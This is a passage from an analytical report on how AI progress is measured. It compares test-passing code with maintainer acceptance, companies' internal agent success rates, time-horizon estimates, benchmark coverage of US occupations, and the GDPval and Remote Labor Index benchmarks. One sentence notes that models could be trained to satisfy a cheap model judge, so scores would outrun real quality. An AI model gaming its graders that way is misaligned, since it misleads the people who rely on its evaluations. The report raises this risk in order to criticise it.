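| All five models, normalised | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, not normalised | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn problems only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx problems only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |

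Leaving out only GPT-5, as the third row does, cuts the difference by more than half. GPT-5 was one of the last of the five models to be released, and its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so including it lowers the later part of the maintainers' trend. On scikit-learn's problems, acceptance rose faster than test scores. But the gap in level is about 20 points or more in nearly every row.

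The choice of unit also matters. The normalised and raw results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 percentage points a year and normalised acceptance by about 18, so the tests overstated the pace in points by about half. But if maintainers had accepted the same share of test-passing patches from every model, at the normalised average of about 57%, acceptance would have risen by 0.57 × 28 ≈ 16 points a year. The actual rise was slightly faster, so passing the tests did not become a worse sign of mergeable code over those 15 months and may have become a better one.

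The ten-point difference still matters for predicting how many finished patches AI will produce per hundred problems. The log-odds of success are a better guide to the trend in capability, because the logistic curves of Epoch and METR are straight lines on that scale. In log-odds, maintainers' acceptance rose only about 20% more slowly than test scores, and with so few models, even that difference could be due to chance.

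### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

Benchmark makers have started to use the maintainer's standard directly. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Cognition launched the second version on 27 October 2026 in the post *FrontierCode 2.0*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

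A score of 49.1% leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, although 100% may not be a realistic ceiling. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. If FrontierCode's standard is similarly strict, even a good human developer wouldn't score 100%.

The score also can't yet show whether models are improving more slowly at writing mergeable code than at writing code that passes tests. To find out, Cognition or someone else would have to run models from several years on the same version of FrontierCode and compare the trend with test results on the same problems. A model judge, which few other benchmarks in Epoch's index use, makes this affordable. But its low cost could also let developers train their models to satisfy it, and the scores could then rise faster than maintainers' opinion of the code.

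### Success rates inside AI companies

Even a mergeable patch is a small, well-defined piece of work. AI companies have looser but more realistic evidence, because they can record what happens when their own staff hand tasks to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company measured how far coding agents are speeding up its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

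| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid but uneven improvement on work that somebody wanted done. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

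Ease of grading doesn't explain that difference very well. A program can check whether serving code produces the right output and how quickly it runs, while noticing that a training run is going wrong can take some judgement. Yet the agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring. Monitoring tasks may be shorter or more routine, or serving code may depend on details of OpenAI's systems that are hard for an agent to find.

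The improvement since March is harder to interpret than a benchmark trend because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Suppose success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, while monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the work and serving code made up the rest. Overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, since The Rundown AI, describing an earlier OpenAI report, notes that troubleshooting and monitoring had grown as agent activities.

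Progress can also be hidden when researchers change which tasks they delegate. Once they trust an agent with easy two-hour tasks, they may try it on harder two-hour tasks, and its success rate will then rise more slowly than its ability. Grouping tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could largely remove the problem by saving a fixed set of real tasks and running old and new models on all of them. The researchers who first assigned the tasks would then judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

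The two reports also count success differently. In the earlier one, according to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required human intervention, and the charts excluded uncertain outcomes. The November estimates count only unaided completions. An unaided completion can still be poor work if the researcher doesn't notice a fault, and an intervention can happen because the researcher changed the plan. In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

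Google DeepMind's evidence seems less favourable to AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety and security report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It found that some components were being automated but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

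That doesn't mean AI failed 88% of the time, because a developer who describes a one-line repair and lets the model write it has still steered the change, even if the model did the work easily. The figure also covers changes of all sizes, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Because it covers only one period, it doesn't give a growth rate either.

Anthropic uses another definition, under which Claude leads a task if it does most of it from a broad prompt while people supervise. By the company's own estimate, reported by The Rundown AI, Claude was leading 26% of this kind of work there by August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A measure with a threshold can jump when many tasks cross it together, so the rise may look larger than the underlying improvement. For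 example, an agent that goes from doing 45% of each task to doing 55% has improved modestly, but the share of tasks it leads rises from 0% to 100%.

### The argument from internal horizons

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, uses the OpenAI and Google figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong. He attributes part of the error to choosing benchmarks that are easy to grade.

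Naam divides the 80% horizons converted from ECI scores by the companies' internal figures for the same models, which gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Multiplying those by 33 and 41 would put the benchmark horizons for the two companies' models between six and seven hours.

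An internal horizon of 12 minutes is roughly what OpenAI's figures imply, even though agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. With the two bands placed at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic curve through October's success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The two horizons are so far apart because success depends only weakly on task length. Doubling the length lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points, so tasks must be much shorter for agents to complete 80% of them.

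That also makes the estimate fragile. Sixteen minutes is far outside both bands, and if the success rate for longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. Tasks of different lengths may not lie on such a curve. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a task's price on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs where price ought to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

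The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the slow end of METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At 80%, it would take about a year and a half to double. Naam used the 80% level when he found slow internal growth between June and October. These estimates are rough because they come from four success rates without error margins, but they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement about how fast the horizon is growing depends on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon also needs far less extrapolation than the 80% horizon.

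Naam has a good practical reason for choosing an 80% success threshold, because an agent that fails half the time needs a lot of checking. Benchmark users should know if long tasks are becoming feasible while short ones stay unreliable, but this would not show that the 50% trend, which METR emphasises, is wrong.

### How much of the gap comes from grading

Converting ECI scores into horizons accounts for much of the 133-fold ratio. In METR's own measurements, reported by Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, so these models' 80% horizons would be roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's reconstruction of 26.7 hours is well above that range. The model-matched horizons of six to seven hours fall within it, so the 33-fold ratio is more credible. Naam lists the objection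 that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, which also applies mainly to the frontier comparison.

METR's regrading study gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining gap is due to automatic scoring. On average, about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests, while normalised acceptance was about 32%. If human grading lowered the log-odds of success on METR's time-horizon tasks by the same amount, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, every horizon would shrink by a factor of about three, or about six without the normalisation.

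On a logarithmic scale, a threefold difference explains about a third of a 33-fold gap, and a sixfold difference explains about half. The other differences must account for the remaining factor of roughly five to ten. This split is very approximate because the calculation applies a result from small repairs to Python projects to AI research. But the grading effect would have to be much larger than METR observed to explain the whole gap.

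Differences in how task length is measured may explain much of the remaining gap. METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI bases its bands on estimates of the human effort its own research work takes. If those estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI would rate the same task as shorter than METR would. In METR's small experiment with its own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The difference should be smaller for METR's self-contained benchmark tasks, where knowing the code helps less, but even a factor of three would matter as much as grading.

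Naam also objects that some internal tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to get an idea to work when the idea is wrong, or to finish a job that requires access the agent doesn't have. METR usually needs a successful human attempt before it can time a task, so its suite contains few impossible tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible ones would be 33 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on the full set, however capable. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

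Benchmark runs and internal work also use different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI's staff can presumably give agents better tools and more computing power than a standard evaluation does, which should lengthen the internal horizon. But the agents also work in a large private codebase alongside other people and experiments that are already running, which could shorten it. Nobody has published a test that separates the two effects.

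A gap of this size can also arise between tasks that programs score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning, even though programs grade both. METR attributes the difference partly to poor perception. The horizons were nonetheless growing at similar rates in these domains. Tesla's self-driving system was a clear exception, at only about 0.6 doublings a year, which shows that some real-world skills improve much more slowly than software skills. Self-driving differs from software in so many ways that its slower improvement can't be attributed to grading.

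The ratio also exaggerates how much harder the longer tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from two minutes to 30. If internal tasks behave the same way, a 12-minute horizon represents almost the same ability as a 30-minute one, so the gap to 6.6 hours is effectively a factor of 13 rather than 33. But the finding also partly supports Naam. Horizons should grow especially quickly where difficulty barely rises, so slow growth at 80% suggests that something other than task length is causing the failures.

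These explanations overlap, so multiplying their factors would count some failures twice. For example, a researcher might step in because the agent's code was unacceptable, the same problem a maintainer would have found. Naam's remaining objection is that ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and errors in that conversion could make the gap larger or smaller.

If human grading always cut time horizons to a third, AI would be about 1.6 doublings behind METR's published horizons, or six months at the current pace, but the growth rate would be the same. Changes in what staff delegate could widen Naam's gap over time by changing the internal success rates, but they wouldn't affect the benchmark scores.

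## Forty-three agent benchmarks mapped to United States occupations

Most of the comparisons so far concern software and AI research, which employ a small share of the workforce. An index meant to track all paid work could be misleading if its benchmarks come mainly from those fields. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market and found that they lean heavily towards computing. They attribute this to convenience, including how easily a program can verify the results, but their data are much stronger evidence that the skew exists than that convenience caused it.

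### How O*NET describes work

The comparison relies on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks, activities and skills each involves. It sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families and lists typical tasks for most of them. Accountants, for instance, are in the Business and Financial Operations family, and one of their tasks is preparing adjusting journal entries. Version 30.2 lists 18,796 tasks for 923 occupations, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

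O*NET also classifies activities that recur across jobs. Its *Competency Frameworks* arranges them in general, intermediate and detailed levels, with example tasks. The general level has 41 activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". Wang and colleagues call the job families "domains" and the 41 activities "skills".

To see how common each kind of work is, the study added employment and pay figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each skill, it multiplied every occupation's workforce by O*NET's importance rating for that skill in that occupation. The results indicate a skill's relative importance across the labour market, but not how many people use it or for how many hours.

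### How a model labelled the benchmarks

A benchmark qualified for the study if the AI agent worked step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks resembled real work. The researchers gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and the two classifications, and asked it to list every domain and skill that applied.

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but GPT-5 labelled only 10,288 of them. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 49,104 of the tasks, and many tasks within a large benchmark are alike. The researchers therefore drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories, and usually kept about 300 from each. This saved money but changed the balance between benchmarks. WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, makes up 17% of all the tasks but only 3% of the sample.

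GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the sampled tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper reports a manual check of 90 tasks, in which two human annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of domains and 89.3% of skills. Its appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Because the students were reviewing labels the model had already chosen, they probably agreed with it more often than if they had labelled the tasks from scratch.

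Some disagreements had no clear right answer. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject, or to computing because it requires programming. This ambiguity matters a great deal for the main result.

### What the benchmarks cover

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). A category counts as covered if it has at least one task, so tasks can be distributed very unevenly even when coverage is high. GDPval has the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with only 220 tasks covering 11 job families and 24 skills.

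The distribution is indeed uneven. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives the number of examples in three large job families:

| Job family | Benchmark examples | Workers | Total annual pay | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 |
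| Management | 676 | 11 million | $1,326 billion | 61 |

Relative to its workforce, computing has more than nine times as many examples as office support and 27 times as many as management.

Wang and colleagues emphasise three job families that have few examples even though, by their estimate, most of the work is digital. Management is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of examples. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%.

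Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper puts computing at 7.6% of US employment, but 5.2 million workers would be 7.6% of only 68 million, less than half the country's workforce. The percentage may count only digital work. As a share of all jobs, 5.2 million is between 3% and 4%, which would make computing even more overrepresented. The summary's 676 management examples would also be 3.5% of the total, not 1.4%, though management is badly underrepresented on either figure.

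The percentages for management, legal work and engineering are shares of 19,179 examples, almost twice the number of tasks in the sample. Each task probably counts once in every domain it belongs to. If so, the roughly 9,380 tasks that received a valid domain average 2.04 domains each. This fits the paper's finding that 77.1% of tasks belong to more than one domain and 8.5% to more than three, which implies an average of at least 1.94.

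On that reading, 45% of the domain labels are for computing, but 92% of the tasks with a valid domain have a computing label. These can't all be programming tasks, because the eight software engineering benchmarks among the 43 supply only about 25% of the sampled tasks. GPT-5 may have added the computing label to many web and office tasks because the agent does them on a computer. The count could also be too high if the researchers counted a task once for each computing occupation it matched. The 25% figure is a safer estimate because it is based on the benchmarks' own subjects, and it is still several times computing's share of jobs.

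The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US* reports 6,840 examples for "Working with Computers" and none for some interpersonal skills, such as guiding and motivating subordinates. Wang and colleagues note that "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" dominate the benchmarks but account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because employment divided among 41 skills averages 2.4% per skill. Nearly every agent benchmark involves working with a computer, whatever else it tests.

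The shortage of interaction with other people is more significant, because most jobs require some interaction. Two benchmarks in the sample, Sotopia and STSS, test social behaviour, but they supply only 340 tasks.

### Benchmarks outside the study

Wang and colleagues left out single-answer benchmarks, which they note are plentiful in many fields with few agent tasks. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to the same 41 activities and found that only 24 activities had any. The other 17 were physical or managerial, which supports the finding that managing people is missing from benchmarks. However, "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the best-covered activities.

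Hudson found fewer activities covered than Wang and colleagues did, despite using ten times as many benchmarks. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, while GPT-5 looked for every skill in each task. Coverage depends heavily on how generously one assigns labels, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

A label also doesn't show which part of the work the benchmark grades, so Hua and colleagues propose recording the activity separately from the evaluated result. The APEX-SWE upload task, for example, is partly record-keeping, but its tests don't check what the records contain. The benchmarks may therefore cover even less of the work that is hard to grade than their labels suggest.

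### Is ease of grading the cause?

Wang and colleagues note that the distribution of benchmarks matches neither employment nor pay, and conclude that builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify. They didn't rate any task for ease of grading. The mismatch is evidence against the idea that builders follow employment or pay, but several other explanations remain.

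Bercovich tells benchmark builders to reject any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun, which is direct evidence that ease of grading influences some of them. But this advice is for people who have already decided to write tasks for a computer terminal, so it helps explain which terminal tasks are kept much more than why so few people build benchmarks of legal work.

The easiest rival explanation to assess is that some work is physical. This can account for the lack of benchmarks for cleaners and stonemasons, but not the lack for lawyers and managers. The 88% figure for management needs some care, though, because the researchers had a model label every O*NET task as either digital or physical. A manager's conversation with an unhappy employee isn't physical labour in the usual sense, so the model may well have called it digital.

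Other studies define digital work differently. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only computer-based tasks that people do more than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) ended up with 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. Wang and colleagues classified 5,806 tasks in 743 occupations as involving computer use. How much digital work the benchmarks miss therefore depends on the definition. Much of what managers do may be missing because it consists of talking to people.

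Benchmark builders' expertise is another plausible cause. AI researchers can write a realistic programming task themselves but would have to hire a lawyer to write a legal one. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of general office work, simulates a software company. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) had to add writing and design tasks to it to represent a wider range of occupations.

Differences in data availability would also concentrate benchmarks in software. For SWE-bench, public code repositories supplied the tasks, the solutions and the tests. Law firms and management teams keep most of their comparable records confidential. Because software tasks have public data and are also easy to grade, it is hard to tell which of the two leads benchmark builders to choose them.

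Customers also want coding tools. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of all agent tool calls through the company's public interface. Developers have good reason to measure what their customers buy. But customers may use agents for coding because agents are good at it, and agents may be good at it because developers can train them with verifiable rewards. Usage data alone therefore can't separate the effect of demand on benchmark choice from the effect of ease of grading.

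### Ratings for 17,951 tasks

A newer dataset allows a rough test of the explanation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, set out to rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 O*NET tasks by reinforcement learning. A model first rejected tasks that require a body, 43.9% of those it scored. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how objectively one can verify the result and whether the work leaves something to grade. A task's score is the average of its eight ratings, rescaled from 0 to 100, and rejected tasks get 0.

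Computing occupations have the highest average score for ease of grading, at 56.1, followed by office and administrative support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Nine of the ten highest-scoring occupations are outside computing, including data entry keyers, payroll clerks and tax preparers. Yet office work has about a tenth as many benchmark tasks per worker as computing, when it should have nearly as many if ease of grading were the main cause of the skew toward computing.

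This is fairly strong evidence that something besides ease of grading contributes to the gap between computing and office work. Ease of grading could still explain much of the gap for management. Chief executives score low because their work often has subjective criteria for success and takes place in settings that are hard to simulate.

The comparison has weaknesses. The score combines verification with other properties, such as whether software can simulate the setting, and physical tasks lower an occupation's average. The model was also instructed to consider methods that might be available within five years, including AI judges, but many of the 43 benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, when their builders had fewer ways to grade work such as a payroll clerk's correspondence.

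### A test within each domain

Comparing tasks within the same domain would be much better evidence than comparing averages. Legal work, for example, includes both finding a citation and advising a client whether to settle. Benchmark builders need legal expertise for both, but a citation is much easier to check. Suppose O*NET lists 100 legal tasks, 40 easy to grade and 60 hard. If benchmarks cover 12 of the easy tasks and 6 of the hard ones, coverage is 30% and 10%. A general shortage of lawyers among builders wouldn't explain that difference.

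A regression could apply this comparison to every domain at once:

log-odds of coverage = a_d + b·G + c·U + k·F

Here G is a task's ease of grading, U is how often people use AI for it, F is how much face-to-face contact the job involves, and a_d is a separate constant for each domain. If b is clearly positive, builders favour easily graded tasks even among tasks with similar demand in the same domain. If the constant for computing stays far above the others, expertise or available data probably matters too.

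Most of the data already exist. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their ratings, and their verification score would be a better measure of G than the full index. *Working with AI* (2025) maps conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET work activities, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses O*NET's ratings of face-to-face discussion. Researchers would still have to match each benchmark task to specific O*NET tasks and record whether suitable data were public.

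The causes would still be hard to separate because tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate. One common factor explains 69% of the variation in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's eight ratings. The ratings could also be circular. A language model trained on text about hundreds of coding benchmarks may rate coding as easy to verify because those benchmarks exist. Human experts could check a sample of the ratings using only the task descriptions.

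If the cost of grading was the main obstacle to covering management and law, benchmarks in those fields should become more common as model judges get cheaper. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents one such benchmark, with 615 questions from business school cases, including whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who disrupts its collaborative culture. A model graded the answers against rubrics derived from the instructors' solutions.

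The best model earned 88.4% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. Scores for OpenAI's models rose by about 23 percentage points over two years, and the gains weren't confined to quantitative questions. The gap between subjective and objective questions was small compared with the differences between disciplines. So a model can cheaply grade at least some managerial reasoning, and AI is quickly getting better at that reasoning. But every case comes with an expert's solution, which a manager facing a new decision doesn't have.

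### What the cause changes

What kind of work is missing from the benchmarks depends on the cause of the skew. If builders left out office work because they know more about programming, many of the missing tasks are as easy to check as the included ones. Progress on payroll or order processing might then resemble progress on existing benchmarks, and adding those tasks would change the trend little. If builders left out tasks because they were too hard to grade, existing benchmarks are much weaker evidence of progress on the missing work.

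Adding occupations to a benchmark doesn't necessarily reduce its selection for tasks that are easy to grade. *ORQA* (2026) builds questions about professional knowledge from authoritative, verifiable sources, so it can extend to many occupations while keeping every question checkable. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) turns O*NET tasks into workplace scenarios in which agents use software tools. This approach improves coverage but probably works best for tasks that leave a clear result in the software.

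The study's percentages also cannot directly replace the shares in an index. Only six of the 43 benchmarks appear in some version among the 59 in the Epoch Capabilities Index: SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, TheAgentCompany, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The index includes many single-answer tests that Wang and colleagues excluded.

The number of tasks in a benchmark is also a poor guide to its influence on a trend. The Remote Labor Index contributes nine tasks to the study, fewer than one in a thousand of those sampled, while WorkArena contributes 300. Epoch's index weights a score by its benchmark's steepness and noise, not by the number of tasks behind it. Hudson's composite also ignores the number of tasks. It weights a benchmark by multiplying three ratings from 0 to 1, for how well the benchmark separates the best models, how many recent models have scores on it, and how new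 those models are. A benchmark rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, even if it has thousands of tasks.

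## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: tasks drawn from paid work

Benchmark builders can also start from paid work, choose tasks that represent it, and only then look for someone who can grade them. Two benchmarks published in October 2025 come close to this. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of well-paid, mostly digital occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mainly from projects that freelancers had already completed. People judge the results of both. If AI improves more slowly at work that a program can't score, scores on these two benchmarks should rise more slowly than scores on automatically graded ones.

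### Choosing GDPval's tasks

To choose tasks for *GDPval*, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the occupations whose workers earn the most in total and do most of their work on a computer. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

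Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts reviewed the tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards that must be found on the web. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

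OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks and reports its scores on those. That is five tasks per occupation, a small sample of any job. The set covers 26 of O*NET's 41 general activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. The professionals also chose which parts of their jobs to submit, and the required format, a written request and a finished piece of work, suits some parts much better than others.

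### How experts compare the work

A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks the work. OpenAI counts how often the model's work beats or ties the human professional's. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

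The 71% agreement between experts is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI counts half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner. Chance also produces a good deal of agreement when one side usually wins. Two graders who each preferred the human's work on a random 80% of tasks would agree 68% of the time. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, chance agreement is only about 50%, so 71% would mean that the experts share some standards but still differ often.

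Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses, and they most often called the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the sample bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's version was better.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, paying $41 on average. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. They added some projects from outside Upwork and ended up with 240, including product animations, architectural plans and music arrangements. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, although the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

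An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of accepted projects is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

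The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these judgements, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% would agree 94.2% of the time. The authors' checks are more informative. They reviewed every success, and two of them regraded 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Even so, the evaluators could have wrongly failed up to 5.8% of projects, which is more than twice the best agent's score.

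### Level and slope

The first six agents each completed 0.8% to 2.5% of the RLI's 240 projects, or two to six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The first figure announced for Fable 5, in July 2026, was 16.1%. It covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

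GDPval scores started much higher. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a win rate of 12.5%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on the same measure by February 2026.

Percentage points would understate progress on the RLI, whose scores are close to zero, so the table uses log-odds:

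| Benchmark | Grader | Models compared | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | June 2024 to September 2025 | about 1.4 |
| WeirdML | Program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 1.6 |
| ARC-AGI | Answer key | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 4.2 |
| RLI | Human evaluators | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |
| APEX-Agents | Model with a rubric | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.6 |

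The first four rows each cover 13 to 15 months. The SWE-bench figure comes from the test scores in METR's study with maintainers, and the WeirdML and ARC-AGI figures come from the curves that Epoch fits for its index. APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%, in February 2026. Mercor, which developed the benchmark, later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% on its leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*.

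On this evidence, human-graded and easily graded benchmarks differ mostly in how high their scores are, rather than in how fast they rise. Experts' preference for AI work on GDPval grew about as fast as scores on SWE-bench Verified and WeirdML. ARC-AGI scores rose much faster, possibly because its puzzles are similar to one another in difficulty. The RLI also kept pace with APEX-Agents, even though its score rose by only 12 percentage points and the APEX-Agents score rose by 39.

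The comparison is rough, especially for the RLI. Opus 4.6 completed just ten projects, so sampling error alone gives the RLI's rise a range of about 0.7 to 2.2. Mercor also released a new version of APEX-Agents between the two scores.

A larger problem is that later agents on the RLI had a better setup. In the first evaluation, sessions in the computer-use setup lasted an hour by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software, but still scored only 4%. Without a rerun of an old model in the newest setup, though, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models.

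GDPval and the RLI also show that human grading alone doesn't determine how high scores are, since both use it and their top scores in February 2026 were 74% and 4%. Many of the RLI failures took little subtle judgement to identify, and a program could have caught some of them. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the first deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%, including an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The low RLI scores seem to come largely from work with images, sound and 3D software, which agents handle badly.

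GDPval also provides weak evidence that the recent acceleration extends to work that experts judge. The best score rose by 1.8 in log-odds over the 15 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1, and by another 1.1 in the four months to GPT-5.2 Pro, so the yearly rate more than doubled. The evidence is weak because the second period is short, the models come from different companies, and OpenAI could have trained its models on similar office tasks after designing the benchmark. About 5% of the tasks are also set at a time that has now passed, such as a market analysis for early 2025, and Brand and Burnham think hindsight may make those easier for newer models.

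A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that progress reaches beyond checkable tasks. It collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text tasks derived from O*NET, and found that AI mostly improves continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. However, the study only included tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so the result doesn't cover the RLI's kind of work.

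Time horizons can't settle the matter either. METR's method assumes that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. GDPval's win rates fit this assumption, but success on the RLI stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. An agent can write the code for an interactive chart in minutes but may fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

### What both benchmarks leave out

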